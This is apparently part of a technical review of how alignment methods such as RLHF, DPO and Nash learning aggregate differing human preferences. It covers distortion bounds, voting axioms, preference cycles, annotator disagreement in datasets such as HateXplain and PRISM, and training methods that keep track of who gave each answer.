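In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) look for hidden groups of people with different preferences. According to Saravanan and colleagues, the paper finds that choices between two options aren't enough to identify the groups, but that richer answers such as rankings can be enough. Saravanan and colleagues suggest using repeats to find out whether people disagree persistently, then rankings to learn how the groups differ.

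### When people remember their answers or differ in consistency

Both papers on repeated answers assume that a person chooses afresh each time. But people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Suppose everyone in population 1 does this 20 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses afresh. They will give the same answer twice 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly the rate in population 2. A developer would then wrongly conclude that there is a lasting disagreement in population 1.

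Waiting a few weeks before asking again might reduce this problem, but people may change their minds in the meantime, which would make firm preferences look weak. Swapping the order of the two responses would at least stop a habit of clicking the first one from looking like a firm preference.

The assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy is harder to check. As with the readers of summaries, the minority in population 2 may be more consistent without caring more. Suppose they prefer B by only 0.5 points, as weakly as the majority prefers A, and their choices are 5.5 times less noisy. They would still choose A 6 per cent of the time, but the mean difference would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, so A would be the better response.

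A smaller difference in noise would also change the answer. B has the higher mean only if the minority prefers it by more than 2 points, so A has the higher mean once the minority's noise is below about 73 per cent of the majority's. Even unlimited repeats can't reveal that percentage, because a strong preference with ordinary noise and a weak preference with little noise produce the same choice frequencies. The developer again needs other evidence to set an exchange rate between people's scales.

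## How much average satisfaction is lost by training on pooled comparisons

A developer who has only anonymous comparisons may pick the response with the lower mean utility, as populations 1 and 2 showed. How much users lose depends on how far apart the two means can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers:

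distortion = the largest value, over all populations, of (best achievable average utility ÷ average utility under the method).

A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average satisfaction, and one with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of it. Gölz and colleagues let the number of answers grow without limit, so the measure excludes errors from small samples.

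### How sharply people choose

Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which β multiplies the difference in utility between two responses. With a larger β, people more reliably choose the response with higher utility. This β is unrelated to the one that set how strongly training pursues a reward. With a β of 5, people choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3 per cent of the time, but they choose a response that is better by 0.1 only 62 per cent of the time.

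These errors can help the answer with the higher average satisfaction win. On a scale from 0 to 1, including the Pell Grant information is worth 1 to the 20 per cent of students with low incomes, and leaving it out is worth 0.1 to the high-income students who make up the rest. If nobody made errors, the answer with the information would get 20 per cent of the votes. With a β of 5, high-income students choose it 38 per cent of the time because they barely care, and it wins with 50.1 per cent. With a β of 10, they make fewer errors and choose it 27 per cent of the time, so it loses with 41.5 per cent.

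So errors carry some information about how strongly people feel, even if each person answers only once. Voting theorists usually assume that voters make no errors. Under that assumption, the Borda count has infinite distortion, and even the best randomized rules do worse as the number of options grows.

### The loss that no method can avoid

Suppose β is 5 and there are many responses, one of which is special.

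| | Share of people | Utility of the special response | Utility of any other | Chance of choosing the special one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 9.2% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Majority | 90.8% | 0 | 0.04 | 45.0% |
| Average | 100% | 0.092 | 0.036 | 50.0% |

Every pair of responses splits the votes evenly, so the data look the same whichever response is special. If each person answers once, a method can only guess, and with enough responses it will nearly always guess wrong. Users then get an average satisfaction of 0.036, when the special response would have given them 0.092, or 2.53 times as much. With two responses, a guess is right half the time and the ratio falls to 1.43.

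Making the minority smaller and the majority's preference weaker raises the ratio very slightly, towards a limit of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this for large numbers of responses. The last column of the table below gives their upper bound for RLHF when nothing limits how far training can move the model.

| β | Chance of choosing a perfect response over a worthless one | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
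|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.60 as a plausible β and call 2.34 a reasonable guarantee.

If people answer more than once, a method could look for patterns in each person's answers. But the limit still applies to any method that avoids favouring a response that loses every majority vote. This seemingly sensible rule would count against the special response if the minority were slightly smaller, because the response would then get just under 50 per cent of the vote against each rival.

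### Two straight lines around a curve

The upper bounds come from enclosing the S-shaped choice curve between straight lines. With a β of 5, the curve is steepest in the middle, where a small difference in utility moves the chance of a choice by 1.25 times that difference. A straight line from the middle to the end of the curve, where the difference is 1, has a slope of only 0.493. For anyone who prefers x to y, the curve lies between these two lines. Since utilities are never negative, it follows that

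share choosing x over y − 0.5 ≤ 1.25 × U(x) − 0.493 × U(y),

where U is average utility. The curve itself doesn't allow this step from individuals to averages, but straight lines do, because the average of a straight-line function depends only on the average of its inputs.

Suppose y is the best response and x gets at least half of the votes against it. The left side is then at least zero, so U(x) is at least 0.493/1.25, or 39 per cent, of U(y). This means the best response is at most 2.53 times as good as x, which matches the lower bound. A method therefore reaches the best possible guarantee if its output never loses to the best response.

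RLHF favors the response with the highest Borda score, which can lose a direct vote to the best response. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to compare both with a typical response. This uses the inequality twice, so the factor of 2.53 is squared to give 6.42. They also prove that RLHF can't match the optimal guarantee. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, compared with β/2 for the best methods. DPO, which skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

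### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Google DeepMind researchers introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the single score with a model that predicts what share of people would prefer one response to another. Two copies of the chatbot then compete to produce the response that more people prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where no rival would win more than half the votes on average. Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery because it may choose between several options at random.

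In Condorcet's cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every response loses to one of the others. A chatbot that gives each response a third of the time loses to none of them. Against this chatbot, A gets 50 per cent of the votes when the chatbot also gives A, 67 per cent when it gives B and 33 per cent when it gives C, for an average of 50 per cent.

When the margins differ, the maximal lottery gives the responses different probabilities. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The lottery then picks B half of the time and A and C a quarter each. B is the most likely because A, the only response that beats it, loses heavily to C. The Borda count instead puts C first, with an average share of 55 per cent, so RLHF without any limit would always produce C, even though 60 per cent of people prefer B to C.

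A response that beats every other in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium is to produce it every time. This isn't always good for average utility. In Shirali and colleagues' example, both unlimited RLHF and Nash learning would write only medium-length summaries, which narrowly win each vote but have the lowest mean reward. The loss is a factor of 1.33, well within Nash learning's guarantee of 2.07 for this example, but Nash learning doesn't reduce it. With two responses, both methods follow the majority. If students chose between the two admissions answers with a β of 10, both methods would leave the grant out.

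### When training must stay close to the original model

Gölz and colleagues set a limit on how far a model can drift from the original, rather than penalizing the drift. To measure drift they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They compare each method with the best policy within that limit, where a policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives its responses.

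An example with a β of 5, which follows their proof, shows how this can hurt RLHF.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Share of votes against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

In a direct vote, 71 per cent of people prefer A to B. But suppose that 99 per cent of the responses in the comparison data are C. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, and the fitted reward puts B above A. This matters if the chatbot can't produce C. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, and C so rarely that the limit rules it out. RLHF then moves the model from A to B, and users get an average satisfaction of 0.030 when they could have had 0.194, about 6.5 times as much. With a β of 10 and suitably adjusted numbers, the factor exceeds 600.

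Nash learning avoids this error because it compares its policy directly with the other policies that the limit allows, and A beats B. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's guarantee holds for any original model, any limit and any way of choosing the pairs. The table gives the approximate bounds when β is large.

| | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between β and β²/4 | grows at least exponentially with β |
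| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible guarantee | β/2 | β/2 |

If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues find this worrying for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often and fits its ranking the same way RLHF fits rewards.

### What the worst case says about ordinary data

The loss can be exponential only if people mostly compare responses that the original model almost never writes. Developers often have the model write the responses that people compare, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion is in that case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao, subtitled "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab worked on both the follow-up and the 2025 paper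 by Gölz and colleagues, so the 2025 bounds are probably not her latest results on RLHF.

The populations used to prove the lower bounds are also unusual. They combine a small minority that cares intensely with a large majority that hardly cares, in proportions that make the votes uninformative. An and Du point out that guarantees in social choice theory are typically worst-case and don't depend on how real data are distributed, so requiring them can rule out methods that work well in practice. In Shirali and colleagues' survey data, the Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions. A distortion of 2.53 therefore doesn't mean that users typically lose 60 per cent of their possible satisfaction.

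Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero lies. If everyone in the example with the special response got 1 more point from every response, nobody would choose differently and the best response would still lead by 0.055 points, but the ratio would fall from 2.53 to 1.05. To read distortion as a share of satisfaction lost, a developer has to decide what counts as a worthless response for each person, which can't be learned from comparisons.

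### Voting axioms and the reply to them

Other critics judge RLHF by conditions like Arrow's, which refer only to rankings. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests RLHF against the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency. Under the second condition, if the majority votes form a consistent ranking, the rewards must reproduce it.

Ge and colleagues assumed that a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and proved that Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can fail both conditions. The Pareto failure arises much as it did for the crude model that rewarded length. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment fits this framework whenever people's utilities are weighted sums of features.

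Giving each response its own free score restores the Pareto principle, because the fitted scores then rank the responses by Borda count. It doesn't restore majority consistency. In an earlier example, response A beat both rivals by 60 per cent to 40 and had the highest mean utility, but B had the highest Borda score.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates such basic conditions. They answer that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. They prove that if exactly one person judges each pair of responses to a prompt, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always puts a Condorcet winner first. Each response then wins either all or none of the votes against a given rival, so its Borda score is the number of rivals it beats. Under this assumption, RLHF still fails both the Pareto principle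 and the condition that a response most people rank first must win.

The proof concerns the recorded answers, however, and if only one person judges each pair, the majority of those answers may not match the majority of users. In the example above, 60 per cent of people rank the responses ABC and 40 per cent rank them BCA. If a different random person judges each pair, A wins both of its contests 36 per cent of the time and B wins both of its contests 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise the answers form a cycle and all three responses tie. RLHF is therefore more likely to put B first than A, although A is the population's Condorcet winner.

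If one person judges all the pairs for a prompt and ranks the answers consistently, RLHF reproduces that person's ranking, which makes them a dictator in Arrow's sense for that prompt. Reward models also use one set of parameters for many similar prompts, so they probably pool answers from different people anyway. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's success on these conditions "largely incidental", since it results from saving money on labels. They recommend that developers who collect several judgments of each pair take a majority vote first. This leads to the Copeland rule, which satisfies all four conditions when everyone supplies a complete ranking.

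### How often preferences form cycles

No set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle, so how often cycles occur matters for any method that relies on rewards. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that with at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe this as a result about a growing number of labellers, but Liu and colleagues keep that number fixed.

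In their first version, Liu and colleagues assume that every ranking is equally likely. With three such labellers, any three responses again have a 5.6 per cent chance of forming a cycle. Xiao and colleagues quote a description of OpenAI's procedure in which labellers ranked between four and nine responses. Four responses contain four sets of three, with 0.22 cycles on average, while nine responses contain 84 sets, with 4.7 cycles on average. A long list will therefore almost certainly contain a cycle, even if any particular three responses rarely form one.

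The second version gives each response a weight. Each labeller ranks the responses by drawing them one at a time, with chances proportional to the weights of those that remain. If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of labellers will prefer it on average. A majority of three labellers can easily get the order wrong by chance, but a majority of 101 would do so less than once in a thousand. Adding labellers therefore makes cycles disappear for a fixed list of responses with different weights. Many of the cycles in this version come from small panels of labellers, not from conflicts in the population.

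A cycle also may not affect the best response. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth is preferred to each of them 51 to 53 per cent of the time, so Nash learning would produce only the fourth. They show that such a winner also becomes unlikely as the list grows, though much more slowly. With three labellers, the probability is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the list only halves the probability.

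Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage of Nash learning, because without a winner it must mix at least three responses and can preserve minority preferences. But when there is a winner, the chatbot would give only that response, even if just 51 per cent of people preferred it to every other.

### Richer reward models and other ways to fit them

Dong and colleagues study how much a reward model loses because it cannot represent cycles. In Condorcet's cycle, each option beats the next by two votes to one, and the model needs a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, to predict each result. The three gaps would have to add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but the gaps between any three scores add up to zero. The best fit gives all three options equal scores, so the model predicts that the winner of each pair gets 50 per cent of the vote instead of 67 per cent.

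A reward model scores a response using only a list of numbers that represents it. If this representation is too crude, it doesn't distinguish between some different responses, so the model can't capture real preferences between them. Dong and colleagues prove that a richer representation reduces this error but can expose more preference cycles, which no scores can fit. In their experiments on simulated data and three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. In principle, a model with a richer representation could give the extra detail no weight and fit the data as well as it would with a smaller one, so the increase in error beyond the intermediate size presumably comes from restrictions on the scores or from imperfect training.

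Other researchers keep the single score but change how they fit it. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reweighted the Bradley–Terry fit so that it satisfies both of Ge and colleagues' conditions. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training objectives that imitate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees least often with voters' pairwise choices. The Copeland objective gives a landslide little more credit than a narrow win.

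An and colleagues tested these objectives only on artificial data, and their consistency theorem for the Copeland version concerns one pair of responses at a time. Bradley–Terry fitting also gives the majority's choice the higher score on a single pair, so the theorem doesn't show that the new objective does better than Bradley–Terry when many pairs share one set of scores.

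## Annotation records that show whether disagreement is error

Pooling can also add information. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if a question has one right answer and people make unrelated mistakes, a majority will be right more often than each person alone. Suppose three annotators, the people who label data for AI developers, each judge correctly 70 per cent of the time whether a post is hateful. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time.

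The theorem holds only if annotators do better than chance. If each were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three would be right 35 per cent of the time. Their errors must also be independent, because three votes are no better than one if the same ambiguous phrase misleads all three annotators.

Above all, it needs a single right answer. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators come from a community where the post counts as hateful, and 40 per cent from one where it is merely offensive. Each annotator reports their own community's answer 70 per cent of the time and the other answer 30 per cent of the time. A randomly chosen annotator says "hateful" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 per cent.

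| Annotators per post | One right answer: majority is right | Two communities: majority says "hateful" | Two communities: label is right for a randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 3 | 78% | 56% | 51% |
| 11 | 92% | 61% | 52% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 79% | 56% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 60% |

With two communities, adding annotators only makes it more certain that the larger one determines the label. Taking just three annotators from each community and keeping one label per community would give everyone the right label 78 per cent of the time.

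The pooled votes don't show which case applies, as with the earlier populations that gave identical answers. Finding out requires recording who gave each answer, repeating questions and letting annotators abstain.

### Datasets that keep each person's answers

Two chatbot datasets, DICES (2023) and PRISM (2024), helped establish the practice of publishing individual ratings along with information about the raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) follows them with Community Alignment, in which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made a median of 67 comparisons each, based on their own opinions instead of a rubric. HelpSteer2 originally gave only the mean score from five annotators but now includes the individual scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Its original release also left out the examples that matter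 most here, those with high disagreement (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024).

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that annotation teams mostly check whether different people agree, and that very few of the practitioners interviewed had measured whether one person gives the same answer to the same question at different times.

### Hateful or merely offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. The test set had 950 disputed posts, and on 405 of them (42.6 per cent) the workers split only between hateful and offensive.

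Muhumuza and colleagues think these annotators draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. They point out that annotators disagreed about 68 per cent of posts labelled offensive, 51 per cent of those labelled hateful and 36 per cent of those labelled normal. But plain error could produce the same pattern, because offensive is the middle category and a careless annotator can mistake an offensive post for either a normal or a hateful one.

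The researchers then trained a language model to predict the labels. It matched the majority label on 80.1 per cent of unanimous posts and 57.9 per cent of disputed ones, a gap of 22 points. Training it on the share of votes for each label made no significant difference. A third model learned 106 annotators' labels separately but averaged its predictions at the end. Its gap was wider, at 28 points. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the labels of disputed posts were never reliable.

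That is probably true, but it would also be true if all the disagreement were error. In the jury example with one right answer, a unanimous label is right 93 per cent of the time (34.3 out of 37.0) and a 2–1 label 70 per cent of the time (44.1 out of 63.0). A perfect classifier would seem to do 23 points worse on disputed posts, even though nobody's values differed. The close match with the measured gap is partly luck, since it depends on the assumed accuracy of 70 per cent, but the example shows that the gap isn't evidence of a conflict of values.

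A better test uses the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs who split between hateful and offensive, 58 per cent had more than half of their highlighted words in common, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Pairs who chose different labels overlapped about as much as pairs who chose the same one, so most of those who disagreed probably hadn't misread the post. Their disagreement could still come from an unclear definition of "hateful", or from close calls that the same person might decide differently the next day. The annotators had to choose one label, and HateXplain has no demographic information about them. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with only three annotators per post, they can't tell different thresholds from noise.

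### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether people's preferences are stable before deciding how to combine them. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20 per cent), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

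They examined 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real preference, and 14 to people forming a judgment on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. They put four cases down to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. But they selected all 44 for being inconsistent and classified them themselves, so these proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

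Their second dataset was PluriHarms, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings. On three pairs that they considered equivalent, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent.

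They also gave each annotator an inconsistency score, which compares the spread of that person's ratings within a theme with the spread in random sets of their ratings. They then simulated a typical project by drawing five annotators for each request and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the label on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline figure for labels flipped by filtering out inconsistent annotators is 18.6 per cent. That is close to the two counts combined (28 of 150), but keeping only the consistent annotators flipped just 17 labels, or 11.3 per cent.

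These flips probably did not come from removing error. Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from benign to clearly harmful, so someone who sensibly rates a mild request at 10 and a severe one on the same theme at 90 may get a high inconsistency score. Someone who judges mainly by theme will get a low one. The more consistent half also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. If that reflects a stricter standard, the filter removed a more permissive view along with any noise.

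Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of them. They add that no consistency check can detect annotators who interpret a question differently from one another but each apply their own interpretation consistently. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

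Li and colleagues' own tests give better evidence of lasting differences. They showed a language model, GPT-4.1, an annotator's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's mean ratings instead. Random lapses wouldn't help predict a person's other ratings. Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, though, since one person's 60 can mean the same as another's 80.

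People can be fairly consistent on other kinds of question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. The sample is small, and similarity is less contentious than harm.

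### When people can accept several answers

Some disagreement exists only because the form allows just one choice. If two people both find answers A and B acceptable and each picks one at random, they will disagree half the time.

The experiment in *Hidden Consensus* removed this requirement. Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics such as religion and language. Three of them saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not. In 225 of 321 cases, a participant accepted more than one answer. On 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants.

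Picking one winner per prompt was misleading. The first answer won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, but a majority supported them on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. The win counts depend partly on how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

*Hidden Consensus* attributes these results to several cultural or historical perspectives being valid at once. The 79 per cent figure can't establish this on its own. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

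The participants' written reasons are more informative. On a prompt about a village proverb, all three accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. But the paper presents such cases as illustrations, without counting them. The experiment shows that a forced choice can hide agreement, but it didn't repeat any questions, so it can't separate lasting disagreement from carelessness. A sample of 20 people also can't show how common either is in Malaysia.

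### Unclear questions and differences between groups

A more direct approach is to ask annotators why they disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators sorted their disagreements into errors, subjective differences and cases where they didn't really disagree. They had first given identical answers on between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. Once the researchers corrected the errors and counted the apparent disagreements as agreement, the figure was at least 72 per cent for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, usually because people had interpreted the comment differently. Not all of it was about values, since two people with the same values can disagree about whether a comment is sarcastic.

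Some disagreement also comes from close calls. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two chatbot answers before choosing one. Those who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with other annotators more often, which the paper interprets as indecision.

Researchers have mostly found weak links between annotators' labels and their social or political characteristics. We might expect stronger links if values caused most disagreement. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, the strongest link was between annotators' political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

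*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed two full datasets of harmful language, with 262 and 1,385 annotators. No recorded trait, such as gender or education, had a clear effect on ratings by itself in either dataset, but a few traits mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. The analysis gave each annotator a separate baseline, so it allowed for some people being stricter than others for unrecorded reasons.

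Most datasets also have too few annotators per item to connect disagreement with groups. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) measured how far ratings of a comment form separate clusters. In datasets with about five annotators per comment, some comments stayed divided however the researchers grouped the annotators. They estimate that 20 annotators per item are enough for a fairly reliable analysis. Gender and ethnicity were linked to division in several datasets, but not always in the same way. For example, the effect for African American raters had opposite signs in the two parts of DICES.

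### How much disagreement comes from values

No existing record shows what percentage of disagreement is error. The closest is PluriHarms, for which Li and colleagues recorded annotators' demographics and asked about their moral values and empathy. Together, these traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination. The content of the requests explained 27.3 per cent.

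Values could play a larger role than the small figures suggest, because people with the same background and similar questionnaire answers can still disagree about a particular request. But we can't attribute all of the unexplained variance to values, because it also includes wavering, slips and different readings of the request. Without identical repeats, we can't separate these sources.

Differences in values probably explain more of the disagreement than recorded traits do, but not all of it. The improvement from using a person's own ratings suggests that lasting differences between people are substantial, but these include consistent habits in using the scale and consistent misreadings of the question. The evidence doesn't justify a developer treating all disagreement as noise or all of it as pluralism.

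Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring how much annotators waver by repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5 per cent repeat rate would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. Developers would still have to ask people for their reasons to find out whether a lasting difference comes from their values or from how they read the question.

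## Training methods that keep track of who said what

Recording who gave each answer helps only if the training method uses that record. Nash learning doesn't, because it starts from the share of all people who prefer each response. Shirali and colleagues propose several methods that use the record, beginning with a small correction to DPO.

### Correcting for the spread between people

When people differ, the pooled share understates their average preference. Suppose half of a group prefers A by 2 points and half prefers B by 1, so the mean is 0.5 in favour of A. If everyone preferred A by 0.5, A would get 62.2 per cent of the votes, but this group gives it only 57.5 per cent, because the S-shaped choice curve flattens towards its ends. Shirali and colleagues add a term for this:

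share choosing A ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V

Here m is the mean difference in utility, V is the variance of that difference across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the example, V is 2.25 and the formula gives 55.8 per cent, which is much closer to the true value than 62.2 per cent.

Anonymous answers don't reveal V, but linked answers do:

1. The developer collects pairs of answers from the same person. The two answers may be about different questions.
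2. A model learns to predict the chance that one person gives a particular pair of answers.
3. The developer applies this model to the same question twice. If everyone had the same chance p of choosing A, the chance of choosing it twice would be p². Any excess over p² measures how much people's chances vary.
4. Dividing the excess by the squared slope of the choice curve gives an estimate of V.

In population 2, B is better by 0.15, but the correction raises A's estimated lead from 0.04 to about 0.05 because the formula includes the size of the spread and leaves out its lopsided shape.

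Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in an artificial setting with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured the middle type's favourite response, although average reward was highest near the other two types' favourites. The corrected version favoured those two favourites, and it came closer to the best policy when the researchers used a stronger correction than their theory implies.

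### Training only on unanimous answers

With more information, a developer can remove the error instead of reducing it. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair of responses, and the types are equally common. Shirali and colleagues prove that training on the unanimous panels alone recovers the mean difference:

1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a person chooses A over B are e^d, where d is that person's difference in utility.
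2. If n people answer independently, the odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are the product of their individual odds, which is e^(d₁ + … + dₙ).
3. The sum in the exponent is n times the mean difference, m. Among unanimous panels, the share choosing A is therefore σ(n × m).
4. The developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to these panels with every score gap multiplied by n, so the fitted gap is m itself.

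When each panel has five people, four from population 2's majority and one from its minority, 32 per cent of the unanimous panels choose A. This corresponds to −0.75 on the logistic curve, and dividing by five gives the correct mean, −0.15. But only 2.8 per cent of panels are unanimous, so the developer has to collect about 178 answers for each unanimous panel.

Shirali and colleagues consider direct methods whose loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, depends on a prompt and its responses only through the probabilities that the trained and original models give them. They prove that with more than three types of people, any such loss that reliably leads to the best policy must ignore every panel whose members disagree.

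The proof uses extreme cases. Suppose one type nearly always chooses A, another nearly always chooses B, and two others waver. The firm types cancel out in the average, so the waverers determine which response is better, but every panel is split. To handle cases with a single waverer correctly, the loss must push the score in opposite directions depending on that person's answer. With two waverers, changing both answers reverses the direction twice, so the loss pushes the score the same way whether both choose A or both choose B. The loss can avoid this error only by ignoring split panels.

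### The experiment on Llama-3-8B

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous method on three simulated types of user, who preferred texts of different lengths. They used 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses for training and 17,104 for testing. For pooled training, one randomly chosen type labelled each pair. For the unanimous method, the researchers repeatedly drew answers from all three types until they agreed. The table shows how often the results matched the true average reward in five runs.

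| | Reward model, pooled | Reward model, unanimous | DPO, pooled | DPO, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 92.3% | 95.3% | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Run 2 | 85.4% | 92.0% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| Run 3 | 88.5% | 94.6% | 68.8% | 75.2% |
| Run 4 | 89.7% | 93.6% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Run 5 | 91.9% | 93.9% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 89.6% | 93.9% | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The unanimous method did better in every run, by 4.3 points on average for both the reward model and DPO. (The paper describes this as 368 extra test cases, though 4.3 per cent of 17,104 is about 735.)

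Some of this gain would probably have appeared even if the three types had wanted the same thing. If everyone prefers A by 1 point, a single answer favours A 73 per cent of the time, while a unanimous panel of three favours it 95 per cent of the time. The unanimous labels were therefore less noisy as well as less distorted by pooling. They also needed at least three answers per pair instead of one, and a developer can't keep asking real people until they agree. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of answers.

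The theorem about split panels doesn't cover this experiment, which had only three types. A less wasteful loss might exist for it.

### A separate reward for each type

Shirali and colleagues consider it more practical to train a reward model for each type, average the rewards, and relabel every pair so that the response with the higher average wins. The developer can then run DPO on the new labels. The theorem doesn't apply because the policy no longer learns directly from the panels' answers, so the developer can use every answer. In population 2, this approach needs about a fifth as many answers as the unanimous method to estimate the mean with the same precision.

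It also requires the developer to train and store a model for every type and to know which type each annotator belongs to. The preferences of small groups are also hard to measure. The minority in population 2 gives a fifth of the answers but accounts for about half of the uncertainty in the mean, because people who nearly always choose the same response reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

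Earlier methods did not use labelled types. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of one score. One version gives each response a bell curve with its own mean and variance, and the other assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced utility levels. Both assume that the chance of choosing A over B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's.

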